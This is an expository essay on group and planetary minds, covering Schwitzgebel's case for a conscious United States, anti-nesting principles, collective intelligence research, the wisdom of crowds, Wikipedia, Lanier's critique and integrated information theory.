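The match with the brain is less impressive than it looks, because the 1/300 isn't based on a measurement and a cell that responds to a wall built in 1950 counts as much as one that responds to a friend's face. The million viewers may also all be watching the same football game. But the argument doesn't require equal totals, since if mice are conscious, fewer than 10^8 neurons can be enough.

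Schwitzgebel doesn't think the quantity of information is enough for consciousness. The information has to serve coordinated, goal-directed responses to the world, and perhaps some sophisticated self-monitoring. A simple computer download presumably wouldn't produce consciousness by itself even at 10^17 bits per second, 100,000 times the rate in his video example.

He thinks the United States does this at least as well as a small mammal. After Al Qaeda attacked New York, the country responded through many branches of government and through the public at large. Its spies found Osama bin Laden, its army goes around mountains, and it watches for asteroids. It also represents itself: the Census Bureau counts the residents, the Pentagon monitors its own actions, and the State Department announces the country's positions. It deals with other countries too, as in its two wars with Germany and the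 peace between them. Some philosophers think that words and other representations have meaning only if they have the right sort of history, and the United States has a long history.

Schwitzgebel agrees that a country's people do all these things, but he argues that this doesn't rule out a conscious country. Materialists believe much the same about a person and their cells, and if having smaller parts that explain everything you do made you unconscious, nobody would be conscious. Some object that a country isn't an organism, but he sees no clear reason why consciousness should require being one. He adds that a country does feed its parts, defend itself and occasionally reproduce by splitting, as Britain did when the United States broke away.

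### Can a conscious thing have conscious parts?

In his blog post *Kammerer's New Anti-Nesting Principle* (2015), Schwitzgebel describes two ways to deny that groups are conscious. One is to find some structural feature, plausibly necessary for consciousness, that individuals have and groups lack. The other is to adopt an anti-nesting principle, which is any rule that no conscious being can have other conscious beings as parts. Since people are conscious, such a rule would mean that the United States could not be conscious, however well organised it was.

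The philosopher Hilary Putnam proposed a rule of this kind in the 1960s. He was a functionalist about pain, but he made an exception for anything with parts that could feel pain separately. His only stated reason was that he wanted to rule out swarms of bees as single pain-feelers. (The exclusion postulate in Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory also prevents nesting, by a different route.)

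The philosopher Ned Block gave a counterexample to Putnam's rule. Suppose tiny conscious creatures get into your brain and each decides to do the work of one neuron. You behave and think as before, and you still report that you are conscious. Yet the rule implies that you now feel nothing, and that a single creature would be enough to cause this.

Schwitzgebel expands his argument in *The Weirdness of the World* (2024), which traces the trouble to a general feature of such rules. Some make your consciousness depend on parts of you that may be too small to affect anything you do or notice. Others make it depend on larger systems that contain you, so you could lose consciousness because of a change outside your brain, even if nothing inside it changed.

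He relies on our intuition that Block's victim would stay conscious, which is in some tension with his telling us not to trust our intuition that the United States isn't conscious. Still, people adopt anti-nesting rules mainly to avoid a bizarre conclusion, which is a poor reason if the rules lead to bizarre conclusions too.

### Four objections from philosophers

Andy Clark is best known for arguing that the mind can extend beyond the head, but he makes an exception for consciousness. He thinks consciousness requires neurons to work in fast, high-bandwidth synchrony, which brains cannot currently achieve with anything outside them. If every conscious being needs this, the United States is not conscious. Schwitzgebel asks us to imagine discovering that some people's brains work very fast but only one step at a time, or meeting planet-sized aliens whose thoughts take hours to travel across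 them. If they behaved as we do, it would be hard to justify calling them unconscious. This is a good reply to a claim about all possible minds, but it doesn't refute a claim about animals on Earth, which is probably all Clark intended and where all our actual evidence comes from.

The other three objections came to Schwitzgebel in correspondence. Fred Dretske argued that whatever the United States represents depends on the conscious states of its people, just as a column of mercury represents the temperature only because people use it as a thermometer. Nobody thinks that this gives the mercury experiences. Schwitzgebel replies that people are outside users of a thermometer but parts of the United States. He says the important thing is that the representations arise within the country and belong to it as a whole, and he thinks that the official American position on North Korea's nuclear programme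 meets both conditions.

Daniel Dennett raised a more practical objection. He thought that calling the United States conscious was more misleading than plainly false, because its behaviour is so limited compared with ours and its organisation so different. Schwitzgebel answers that the country probably does more things than any one person does, and that we can call it conscious without assuming that its experiences resemble ours or claiming to know what enforcing an embargo feels like.

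David Chalmers suggested, but didn't endorse, an objection that is harder to dismiss. The country's abilities may come mostly from the abilities of its people and only slightly from the relations between them. If an anthead had two small people in its hump instead of ten million insects, and they talked constantly and controlled the body together, the creature would seem from outside to be a single intelligent being. But it would plausibly contain only two streams of experience, one for each person, and not a third.

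Schwitzgebel says this objection defeats his argument only if the United States has no complex ability that comes largely from the relations between people, and no conscious being gets the relevant abilities largely from its subsystems. He thinks both are risky to assume. When a rabbit spots a snake, its visual subsystems may do most of the processing and then pass the result to the rest of the animal. Some scientific theories describe human minds similarly, with specialised subsystems that share their results through a common workspace. He also points out that the two people in the hump exchange information slowly, while 300 million Americans exchange a vast amount.

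That answers the objection as Chalmers put it, but an important difference remains. Unlike a rabbit's visual system, a citizen can plan, speak and wonder what ought to be done next, and often does so on the country's behalf.

### Kammerer's refined principle

François Kammerer built a more careful anti-nesting principle on roughly this difference. Kammerer (2015), in *How a materialist can deny that the United States is probably conscious*, starts with a whole whose organisation would normally be enough for some conscious state. The whole lacks that state, he proposes, if two conditions both hold:

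- (A) At least one part plays a role that it could not play without conscious mental states that represent the whole, such as beliefs about what the whole is or should do.
- (B) If no part played a role of that kind, the whole would no longer have the organisation that normally suffices for the state.

The United States meets both conditions. Its citizens have thoughts about it, and it couldn't behave as it does if they didn't know they formed a country, or if simple computers replaced them. The antheads still count as conscious, because their insects don't represent the whole animal and neurons could do the insects' work. Block's victim also counts as conscious, because an ordinary neuron could do each tiny creature's job, even if the creatures know whose brain they are in.

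The principle applies to particular conscious states, so a whole can lack some and keep others. Suppose the creatures in your brain start making you talk about a theorem too complex for any human to understand. According to Kammerer, you would have no conscious thoughts about the theorem, but you would still hear yourself talking and have your ordinary experiences. He justifies the principle with a form of Occam's razor. We shouldn't attribute consciousness to something if the mental states of others already explain its behaviour, which is why we don't attribute a puppeteer's feelings to the puppet.

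A commenter signing as FJA had suggested a similar rule a year earlier, under Schwitzgebel's post *An Objection to Group Consciousness Suggested by David Chalmers* (2014). Schwitzgebel asked in response why, if people could form a group mind by interacting in a rather stupid way, adding intelligence to their interactions should make that mind disappear. I think this simple response is as good as anything in his later reply.

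*Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* (Schwitzgebel, 2016), the formal reply, argues that the principle still allows some groups of people to be conscious. Kammerer accepts this, and Schwitzgebel's real aim was to show that some actual or easily arranged group is conscious. The principle might even allow the United States to be conscious. Schwitzgebel's best guess is that the relevant entity includes residents, citizens and their artefacts, especially computers, and perhaps the air between people, but not the land or unharvested crops. When Americans think about "the United States", they may instead mean the government, the nation or the territory. If no American represents the entity Schwitzgebel describes, condition A doesn't hold.

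His next concern is that a group's experience could come and go for no good reason. Leo, a member of a conscious group, manages its video feeds from part of the Tonga Trench. On Monday he doesn't know that the group exists. On Tuesday he finds out, but works as before. On Wednesday he is depressed, and keeps working only because the group would otherwise stop seeing that part of the trench. Now his contribution arguably requires a thought about the group, so the group loses its visual experience of the place. On Thursday Leo feels better and the experience returns, although the group has processed the same information in the same way all week.

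Kammerer could reply that the job never required such a thought, since Leo did it well on Monday. But Schwitzgebel says that if "requires" is that strict, almost nothing will meet condition A. Functionalists generally think that any mental task breaks down into steps so simple that none of them needs consciousness.

The last concern is about Occam's razor. If we stop believing in a mind whenever something at a lower level explains the behaviour, we might have to stop believing in human minds too, because cells could in principle explain what people do. Group-level explanations are also often simpler. For example, an army landed at a certain place because that place offered the clearest route to the capital. Explaining the landing through the motives of every general, sergeant and private would take far longer.

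This last reply doesn't fully answer Kammerer's point, which was about needing fewer minds in an explanation rather than fewer words. Strategists can talk about what an army wants without thinking that it feels anything. Both philosophers have little evidence beyond judgments about imaginary cases, and I don't think those are reliable enough to settle the matter.

### What the "if" covers

Someone can also stop the argument earlier by denying that rabbits or the aliens are conscious. They could claim that consciousness requires language, but that excludes dogs and babies, and may not even exclude the United States, which issues threats and describes itself in words. A more popular claim is that consciousness requires neurons or something very like them.

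Block himself leans that way, despite his counterexample to Putnam. Pautz and Stoljar, in *Introduction: Themes in Ned Block's Philosophy of Mind and Consciousness*, quote his best-known case, in which a billion people in China use two-way radios to act as the brain of an artificial body. Satellites display letters that they can all see. The system could be functionally equivalent to you for an hour or so, but Block doubts that it would have any experiences. John Searle similarly denied that any arrangement of beer cans, wire and windmills could be conscious.

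Schwitzgebel objects that people who rely on common sense to reject conscious beer cans would also accept conscious Martians. Block and Searle therefore need to explain what matters about neurons, and he thinks the best-developed explanations cite features that the United States also has.

He has since changed his argument that the aliens are conscious. In a recent draft, Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober argue that sophisticated species have probably evolved many times in the observable universe, from various materials, so it would be a strange coincidence if only we, or only we and a few others, were conscious. They disagree about whether this reasoning extends to computer chips. In a blog post, *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* (2026), Schwitzgebel says he can't rule out a special role for biology, but puts the burden of proof on anyone who asserts one.

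"Materialism" is therefore not quite the right name for the condition in his title, because a materialist who thinks consciousness requires living tissue can reject the conclusion. Chalmers isn't a materialist, but he thinks that consciousness goes with the right functional organisation, and Kammerer points out that his principle is compatible with that view as well. The crucial premise is that the right organisation is enough for consciousness, whatever implements it.

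Schwitzgebel calls his claim "conditional and gappy" and isn't fully convinced of it. When he emailed prominent materialists about it, around half of those who replied didn't rule out a conscious United States, but very few materialists have argued in print that the country is conscious. According to Schwitzgebel, William Lycan and Bryce Huebner accept that specially organised hypothetical groups could be conscious, but don't extend this to any existing group. He lists four possible responses to his argument. One could accept the conclusion, reject materialism, look for a theory that excludes the United States, or stop theorising, and he rejects only the last.

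### How much of this applies to the internet?

The steps about rabbits and aliens apply to the internet as well as they do to a country, since they don't mention any particular group. Step 5 is the difficult one, and the answer depends on whether "the internet" means the machines alone or includes the people who use them:

| Feature | United States | The machines alone | Humanity with its machines |
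|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered parts that exchange signals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A huge exchange of information | Yes | Yes, though much of it is simple transfer | Yes |
| Coordinated action by the whole | Wars, laws, a watch for asteroids | Mostly local repairs, such as sending traffic around a broken link | Rare, and mostly through separate countries and companies |
| Reports about the whole | Census, official statements | Technical measurements that engineers collect and use | Worldwide statistics, but hardly anyone who can speak for everybody |
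| Dealings with others of its kind | Diplomacy, trade, war | None | None known |

The internet easily exchanges enough information to meet the requirement for quantity, and one of Schwitzgebel's own estimates was about online video. But a million people watching video is much more like his example of an enormous download than like a country responding to an attack.

Leaving the users out also brings back Dretske's objection. Schwitzgebel could answer it because citizens are parts of the United States. If the internet is only machines, the people who write and read its pages are outside it. But a page is about dogs largely because of those people, much as what a thermometer's reading means depends on whoever reads it. Counting the users as parts solves this problem, but then the candidate for consciousness is humanity together with its computers.

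Schwitzgebel has doubts about whether humanity as a whole is conscious, because it may lack the rich behaviour of a single country. It doesn't appear to talk or socialise with other entities of its type, and organised top-down control is less common than within a country.

Some of these shortcomings are more serious than others. The last rabbit on Earth would still feel pain, so having no peers can't rule out consciousness, though it does remove a source of evidence. Speech isn't essential either, because rabbits don't have it. The lack of coordinated action matters much more. A rabbit's whole body responds when it sees a fox, and a country can respond as a unit when it is attacked. The internet's users have no comparable way of acting together, and in a war they are often on opposite sides.

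Kammerer's principle is less of an obstacle for the internet than for the United States. People can send messages and watch videos without thinking about the whole network, so condition A often won't hold. Kammerer accepts that we could already belong to a conscious group without knowing it, but the internet would still need the kind of organisation that normally suffices for consciousness. The principle is also a problem for the Brussels group's hope that humanity will become a global brain by becoming aware of itself. If people began to act together only because they were thinking about the global brain, then on Kammerer's principle their new behaviour could not give it any new conscious states.

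Schwitzgebel says he doesn't know whether Google would be conscious if the United States is. A large company has more of the relevant features than the internet does, since it acts under one name, publishes accounts of itself and negotiates with other companies. Schwitzgebel rejects anti-nesting principles, so on his view conscious companies and countries wouldn't rule out a larger mind that contains them, but that mind would need coordinated behaviour of its own. For now, his argument makes a better case for many group minds that communicate over the internet than for a single planetary one.

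## The case that people online think together without forming a mind

A sceptic can also reject the smaller group minds, and say that what happens online can be explained without any group mind. People leave questions, answers and corrections where others can find them, and computers store and sort them. On this view the internet is a shared medium, much as paper and the postal service were, and separate people and programs do the clever things that happen on it.

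Anyone who holds this view has to explain why the network's size doesn't count against it. They also have to show how a group without a mind of its own can achieve what none of its members could alone.

### The argument from size

Koch estimated that the internet had 10^18 transistors, compared with 10^15 synapses in a brain. He told Slate that one of his nerve cells feels nothing, but that together with 100 billion others it can feel pain and experience the colour blue. By the same reasoning, computers that feel nothing might together form a whole that feels something.

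The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski had made a similar comparison a few years earlier in *When will the Internet become aware of itself?* (2006). He estimated that the human cortex could store about 10^15 bits, assuming each of its 10^14 synapses holds around a byte, and that its potential bandwidth was about a terabit per second. Both figures were close to his estimates for the internet of the time, and he expected the internet to surpass the cortex by 2015.

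If quantity were enough, the internet would have been conscious for years. Sejnowski ends by remarking that, for all we know, it is already aware of itself. But the same reasoning would make many other things conscious. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, writing for Science 2.0, asks why ecosystems aren't conscious too, if complexity is all it takes. Koch has an answer, because on his view the parts also have to be connected in the right way. But that condition then matters much more than the number of parts.

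Replying to Koch, Dennett told Slate that the connections in brains "are deeply organized to serve specific purposes" and that human brains have architectural features that even chimpanzee brains lack. He asked how likely it is that a network built for entirely different purposes would happen to share enough of those features to be a conscious mind. Carroll's point about natural selection explains how brains came to be organised this way. They went through millions of generations of selection, and an animal that combined sight and smell badly would have tended to leave fewer offspring.

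Sejnowski thinks the internet's growth has looked more like biological evolution than engineering, and websites, protocols and companies do compete. But that competition rewards parts that people find useful. There is only one internet, so there is no population in which more mind-like internets could outcompete the others.

The differences are easier to see side by side:

| | Human brain | Internet |
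|---|---|---|
| Units | About 86 billion neurons | Several billion computers in 2012, each with hundreds of millions of transistors |
| Connections | About 10^14 synapses; two cortical neurons in the same millimetre-wide column have roughly a 1 in 100 chance of a direct connection, and distant ones a 1 in a million chance | Cables and radio links that can carry data between almost any two machines on request |
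| What changes a connection | Largely the activity of the neurons on either side of it | Owners who install equipment, programs that choose routes according to traffic and, on the web, people who edit pages |
| What the whole is for | Keeping one animal alive and guiding what it does | Moving data for whoever sends it |

The internet is arguably better connected than the cortex, since it can link any two of its parts and the cortex can't. Sejnowski points out that only a small fraction of what a patch of cortex computes reaches other areas. The last two rows are less favorable to the idea of a planetary mind. Changes in a brain's wiring affect how a single animal copes with its surroundings, while changes in the internet suit millions of owners who want different things.

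Dennett conceded that the internet could be the physical basis of a planetary mind, calling it "the right kind of stuff with the right sort of connectivity". Pigliucci thinks Dennett conceded too much. If the material doesn't matter, there is no right or wrong stuff, and if it does, somebody needs to show that silicon will do. Dennett could probably answer that transistors are the right stuff for a chess computer because an engineer can arrange them to play chess, although a heap of transistors will never start playing by itself.

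Pigliucci suspects that the material a mind is made of matters. He borrows a comparison from Searle, who pointed out that a computer can simulate every reaction in photosynthesis without producing any sugar. The comparison is persuasive if consciousness is like sugar, but less so if it is like arithmetic, because a computer that simulates someone adding up a bill does arrive at the total. Pigliucci's point about complexity doesn't depend on whether the material matters, since even a functionalist can agree that a mind needs a particular kind of complexity and not just a lot of it.

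Dennett's and Carroll's arguments make it very unlikely that the internet became conscious by accident, but they are much weaker against a network that somebody organises on purpose, as Heylighen, Bollen and Goertzel all hoped to do.

### Measuring how clever a group is

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists summarise with a single statistical factor, general intelligence. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, looked for the same pattern in groups. If groups that do well on one task usually do well on others, each group has a measurable level of collective intelligence, which they called c.

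In their first study, 120 people worked in groups of three for up to five hours. The tasks included visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgments and negotiations over limited resources. The groups' scores on different tasks had an average correlation of 0.28. In a factor analysis, which identifies a few underlying quantities that could account for such correlations, the first factor explained 43% of the variation in the scores and the next explained only 18%. In individual intelligence tests, the first factor typically explains 30% to 50%.

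Each group then played draughts against a computer. A group's c score correlated with its result at 0.52. Its members' average intelligence correlated at only 0.18, which could easily be chance with 40 groups. A second study, with 152 groups of two to five people, produced nearly the same factor and ended with an architectural design task. Individual intelligence predicted how well 63 people did that task alone, but when groups did it, c was a significant predictor and the members' average intelligence was not.

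Woolley and colleagues also found that groups scored higher on c when their members were good at judging emotions from photographs of people's eyes, and lower when a few people did most of the talking. Groups with more women also scored higher, largely because the women were better at judging emotions from the photographs. Cohesion, motivation and satisfaction didn't predict c.

This result helps the sceptic. The groups had an ability that nobody could have worked out from their members' test scores, but the best clues to its source are ordinary parts of conversation, such as noticing how someone else feels and letting them speak. If three people play draughts well together, that is no reason to think they have formed a fourth mind.

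Researchers still dispute whether there is a single factor, c. Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for one. How the group worked together predicted c best, followed by the members' individual skill and then by who was in the group. But Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, point out that the 22 studies were all the research team's own, that only about half of them had been published, and that the analysis left out other researchers' tests.

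Those other tests have gone less well. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) collected 19 samples, only seven of which were independent of Woolley and her co-authors. Woolley and her co-authors reproduced the factor in all their attempts, but every independent attempt failed at least partly. Across eight samples, c correlated with performance on a separate task at 0.26, half the figure for the draughts game in the original study. The correlation for members' average intelligence was lower still, at 0.06, but that estimate rests on five samples. About 80% of the studies were too small to detect such correlations reliably.

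Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six samples and found that the general factor, c, explained little of the variation on many of the tasks. They also suspected that some groups had hardly tried, which would lower those groups' scores on every task and could by itself make scores on unrelated tasks rise and fall together. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, replied that the data did not support that explanation. Another theory is that c is mostly individual intelligence. According to Rowe and colleagues, the psychologists Bates and Gupta found that members' average IQ accounted for around 80% of the differences between groups.

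The structure of the factor has also become more complicated. In their own experiment with 85 students in 29 groups, Rowe and colleagues found that two factors fitted better than one, though 29 groups is a small sample for choosing between models. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) went back to data from 22 studies with the same number of people and groups, and now favour a hierarchical model with three factors: collective memory, attention and reasoning.

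Results for groups that meet online are mixed too. Engel, Woolley and colleagues, in *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?*, compared groups that spoke face to face with groups that could only type. According to Rowe and colleagues, the first factor explained 49% of the variation among the speaking groups and 41% among the typing ones. Barlow, in *Collective intelligence is not necessarily present in virtual groups*, found instead that performance depended more on what the task required and how people communicated than on how intelligent they were. When he and Alan Dennis studied 86 virtual groups, only three of the six correlations between tasks were positive.

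Much of this dispute doesn't affect whether the internet is a planetary mind. These groups had two to six members, who all knew what they were supposed to do. The billions of people online have never taken on a set of tasks together, so nobody knows how they would score. If c is real, some small teams are better than others at most things, and if it isn't, a group's abilities are a collection of separate skills, which look even less like those of a single mind.

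### Why an average can beat the people who made it

The members of a group don't always need to cooperate, or even to meet. Often the average of many people's guesses is closer to the truth than most of the guesses are. A piece of algebra called the diversity prediction theorem helps to explain why:

collective error = average individual error − diversity

The collective error is the squared distance between the average guess and the truth. The average individual error is the mean squared distance of the guesses from the truth. Diversity is the variance of the guesses, or their mean squared distance from the average guess. The collective error equals the average individual error minus the diversity, which is never negative, so the collective error can't be larger than the average individual error. But a few wild guesses can still pull the average further from the truth than most of the guesses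 are.

Suppose a jar holds 100 jelly beans and four people guess 64, 84, 114 and 154. The best guess is out by 14, but the average is 104, which is out by only 4. The guesses that were too high have mostly cancelled the ones that were too low. Now suppose that all four see the average and move halfway towards it:

| | Guessing alone | After moving halfway to the average |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 64, 84, 114, 154 | 84, 94, 109, 129 |
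| Average guess | 104 | 104 |
| Average individual error | 1,166 | 303.5 |
| Diversity | 1,150 | 287.5 |
| Collective error | 16 | 16 |

Each person's guess has improved, but the group's guess has not changed. The four now look much more like people who know the answer, although together they have learned nothing new.

This example doesn't require a group mind. Nobody has the figure of 104 in their head until someone calculates it. Someone also has to choose how to combine the guesses, and that choice can change the result enormously. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, asked students in Zurich how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. The true figure was 198. The ordinary average of their first guesses was 838, because a few people guessed far too high. The geometric mean, which is based on the average of the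 logarithms and so gives very large guesses less weight, was 174. Over all six questions, the ordinary average was closer to the truth than an individual's first guess in only 21% of cases. On a logarithmic scale, the average was closer in 77%.

*Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* gathered more than 500,000 responses to 1,000 questions. The researchers took the median as the crowd's answer to numerical questions and the most popular choice for the rest. These rules are sensible, but the researchers, not the crowd, chose them.

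The Zurich experiment mainly tested what happens when people can see one another's guesses. The 144 students, 12 to a session, sat in separate cubicles, where they could not argue, persuade or show off. They answered each of six questions about Swiss geography and crime five times and were paid for every answer close to the truth. On two questions they got no information about the others' guesses, on two they saw the average after each round, and on two they saw everyone's guesses.

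Even so, the guesses became much less diverse in the groups that got information, while the collective error hardly changed. The guesses also shifted so that the true answer lay closer to the edge of their range. The students became more confident. Lorenz and colleagues warn that a government that consults a panel of experts who have heard one another's opinions may get a narrow set of answers that doesn't contain the right one.

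"Undermine" is a strong word for this, however. Diversity fell and the collective error also fell slightly, so by the theorem the individual guesses must have become more accurate on average. But the groups lost the warning that a wide spread of opinions gives, which is serious for anyone who has to act on their advice.

Other research has found that social influence can make estimates more accurate. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) describes the Zurich result as surprising, because in earlier work people became more accurate when they answered anonymously, saw statistics or arguments from the last round and then answered again. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, offer a way to reconcile the findings. They reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that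 the effect depends on how the first guesses are spread. When the guesses are spread fairly evenly around a centre, groups do better if everyone has an equal say. When a few guesses are far too high, as with the Swiss murders, groups can do better if some people have more influence than others. An influential person is unlikely to be one of the few with an absurd guess, so giving their opinion extra weight dilutes the absurd guesses.

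On the web, people usually see ratings, votes and earlier comments before they add their own, so their opinions are seldom independent. This is a practical problem for anyone who wants to draw on the wisdom of crowds online. The wisdom of crowds is also a strange argument for a planetary mind, because in its classic form the effect works with people who have never communicated, and someone outside the group combines their answers. Neurons presumably have to interact for a brain's activity to form a single mind.

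### Wikipedia as a test case

Wikipedia's editors respond to one another, and together they have written something that none of them could have written alone. If people online are forming a mind anywhere, Wikipedia is a good place to look. In *Group Minds and the Case of Wikipedia* (2014), the complexity scientist Simon DeDeo studied almost a million edits to 62 heavily edited pages, concentrating on reverts, in which one editor undoes another's work. He concluded that Wikipedia has mental states of a sort.

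These pages were quarrelsome, and most peaceful stretches between reverts lasted less than a day. But the longer a stretch had lasted, the less likely the next edit was to end it. DeDeo found that the chance of a revert after k peaceful edits was roughly

P = p / (k + 1)^α

where p is the chance immediately after a revert and α averages about 0.5. If p is 0.4 (an invented figure), the chance falls to 0.2 after three peaceful edits and to 0.1 after fifteen.

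To explain this, he first modelled the editors as rational individuals. Each decides whether to revert by weighing the benefits of cooperation against the risk that the next editor will undo their work, and expects that editor to care only about the latest move. This model wrongly predicts that the chance of a revert stays constant. It can produce the observed decline if editors' wishes and expectations both shift towards cooperation as the peace goes on. But more than half of the users were active on a page for less than a day, so they had little time to learn about one another. DeDeo thinks it unlikely that any real editor has the beliefs and desires that the equation implies, and he attributes them to the group instead.

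He also found that the group's behaviour depended more on what its members did than on what they said. Among people who had made one of the last ten edits, the chance of a revert fell much faster, roughly in proportion to 1/k. Whether people had recently used the "talk page", where editors discuss an article, made hardly any difference.

A mix of calm and heated stretches of editing could explain at least some of the pattern. If half of all stretches are calm, with a 10% chance that any edit is a revert, and half are heated, with a 50% chance, then the overall chance immediately after a revert is 30%. Most heated stretches end quickly, so the stretches that last through three peaceful edits are mostly calm, and the chance at that point is only about 16%. It has nearly halved without anyone changing their mind. DeDeo acknowledges that the mix of active editors shifts as conditions change,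 and he deliberately averages over slower changes in a page's circumstances. A falling chance of reverts is therefore weak evidence that the group's beliefs have changed, even if describing it that way makes the equation easier to use.

DeDeo compares talk of his group states to economists' talk of what "the market" believes, which doesn't imply that any trader believes it. A sceptic can accept this as useful shorthand. DeDeo also says that Wikipedia's users interact too seldom through the site to justify any claim that these states come with conscious experience. He and the sceptic largely agree about what is happening on Wikipedia, but disagree about whether to call these group states a mind.

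People, or programs they have written, change Wikipedia's articles, and the site keeps every version and lets the next visitor undo a mistake. Its rules discourage people from reverting a page more than three times. This support helps a great deal because it lets someone who stays for ten minutes build on the work of someone who left years ago. But if all the editors and their programs stopped tomorrow, the articles would stay as they are, including any mistakes.

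Schwitzgebel would point out that a brain does nothing without its neurons either. But a neuron doesn't understand what the brain is thinking about, whereas a Wikipedia editor who corrects a date understands the sentence, knows why the old date was wrong and may have a view on the whole article. The thinking the article needed happened in people's heads, and the site passed the results from one person to the next.

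### Lanier and the missing authors

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier once made a short experimental film, and Wikipedia described him as a film director. Whenever someone corrected this, another editor changed it back within a day. In *Digital Maoism*, Lanier (2006) used the story to introduce a broader complaint about people who talk as if the internet had a mind.

Lanier objected that talk of a hive mind hides the individuals who do the work. A scientist's page on a university website has an author, a purpose and a tone, which help a reader to judge it. When the same text appears on Wikipedia, it loses these and seems to come from an oracle. Sites that collect material from other sites make the problem worse. Kelly had recommended popurls, which gathered links from sites that were themselves gathering links, as the best way to "watch the hive mind". Lanier, who called the hive mind "for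 the most part stupid and boring", looked at the site on 27 May 2006. It reported a record for simultaneous ice cream eating, but it buried a serious earthquake in Java and omitted an experimental treatment that might prevent nerve damage in people with diabetes.

Lanier accepted that crowds can be brilliant at guessing the number of jelly beans in a jar or at setting a price. But he pointed out that clever individuals "put the jellybeans in the jar". Somebody has to decide which question is worth asking, and in a market somebody has to invent the product before buyers can settle its price.

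The writer Douglas Rushkoff thought the danger was exaggerated. In a passage quoted in Edge's *Responses to Jaron Lanier's Crit of Online Collectivism* (2006), he found it hard to fear that Wikipedia's participants would soon remake the social order. But he sympathized with the rest of Lanier's argument. In *Response to Jaron Lanier's Digital Maoism* (2006), he read it as a plea for individuals to keep a check on collective projects, and agreed that blind faith in the collective is as risky as blind faith in a dictator.

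A better reply is that Wikipedia keeps a public record of every edit, which let DeDeo count about 84,000 usernames and 140,000 numerical internet addresses on his 62 pages. A reader who wants to know who wrote a sentence can often find out, at least as far as a pseudonym. Lanier is right that hardly anyone looks, and that a pseudonym gives little idea of the person behind it. But we can talk about a group and still recognize its individual members.

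Lanier said he wasn't trying to settle whether a planetary mind exists. Most of his complaint is about credit and responsibility, and it would stand even if there were such a mind, since the people who wrote its thoughts would still deserve to be named and paid. But he also thinks people lower their standards to make a machine or a collective seem intelligent, and supply the coherence themselves. If he is right, the feeling that the internet is speaking with one voice is poor evidence that it has a mind.

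### When everyone asks the same machine

AI chatbots come closer to a single voice than anything Lanier was criticising. They learn from the work of a huge number of authors and answer without naming most of them. They could also make their users think more alike, and the jelly bean example suggests when that would matter.

Suppose the four people ask the same chatbot before they guess, and its answer leads each of them to guess 30 higher, giving 94, 114, 144 and 184. The guesses are as diverse as before, but their average rises from 104 to 134. Averaging cancels errors in opposite directions, but not an error that everyone shares. If the chatbot instead gives the correct answer and everyone moves halfway towards it, the guesses become 82, 92, 107 and 127. Diversity falls to about a quarter of what it was, yet the average improves to 102. So when a question has a right answer, losing some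 variety may be worthwhile if the chatbot is usually right.

Relying on the same chatbot is harder to justify when there is no right answer to converge on. If a hundred people each bring a different idea for a story or an experiment, the group has a hundred to choose from, but if they all pick from the same ten chatbot suggestions, it has at most ten, even if each is better than what most of them would have thought of alone. These numbers are only illustrative, and how much chatbots narrow people's ideas depends on how varied their answers are and how closely people follow them.

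Thinking more alike would not bring people any closer to forming a planetary mind. Two people who read the same newspaper may end up with the same opinions, but neither has access to the other's thoughts, and nothing combines what they know. The regions of a brain, by contrast, do different jobs and constantly affect one another. People who all got their ideas from one chatbot would agree more often but have less to learn from one another.

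## Whether the network is integrated enough to be one thing

The internet can connect almost any two of its machines, but the parts of a mind must also depend on one another so much that the whole cannot be divided without losing something. Integrated information theory is the best-known attempt to measure this interdependence. The psychiatrist and neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed the theory, with Koch as a prominent collaborator. They identify consciousness with integrated information, or phi.

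### Why connection is not enough

*Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems* (Balduzzi and Tononi, 2008) compares a person with a digital camera. A camera sensor with a million light detectors, each either on or off, has 2^1,000,000 possible states, enough to respond differently to every frame of every film ever made. The detectors share a battery and a memory card but don't affect one another, so the camera would work just as well if someone cut the sensor into a million separate detectors. But when surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the brain's two halves, the patient's experience splits, and the right half of the visual field becomes separate from the left.

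Parts that all do the same thing don't make a mind either. During a generalised seizure, neurons fire strongly and in step, but the patient loses most or all consciousness. Having many neurons isn't enough. Tononi and Koch (2015) point out that the cerebellum has more neurons than the cortex but doesn't give rise to consciousness. In their theory, this is because the cerebellum's wiring integrates much less information than the cortex's.

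One can accept all this and still doubt that consciousness is the same thing as integrated information. Integration might be necessary for a mind but not sufficient. Even then, phi would be worth measuring, because on almost any view a network that consists of independent parts is not a single mind.

### Phi for two switches

The simplest version of phi compares two kinds of prediction. It takes the information that the whole system's past gives about its present, and subtracts the information that each part's past gives about that part's own present:

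phi = I(whole's past; whole's present) − Σ I(part's past; same part's present)

Here I is mutual information, which is measured in bits. One bit is what you learn from seeing how a fair coin landed.

Suppose two nodes, A and B, can each be on or off, and all four combinations are equally likely at the start. In the first network, each node copies the other's last state. In the second, each node copies its own.

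| | Each copies the other | Each copies itself |
|---|---|---|
| What the whole's past tells about its present | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| What A's past tells about A's present | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| What B's past tells about B's present | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Phi | 2 − 0 = 2 bits | 2 − 2 = 0 bits |

Both networks are perfectly predictable if you can see both nodes. But in the first, someone who watches only A can't tell what A will do next, because that depends entirely on B. In the second, neither node affects the other.

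The answer also depends on how often the network is observed. After two steps, each node in the first network returns to its original state. Someone who looked only at every second step would see two nodes that each seem to copy their own state, and would calculate a phi of 0.

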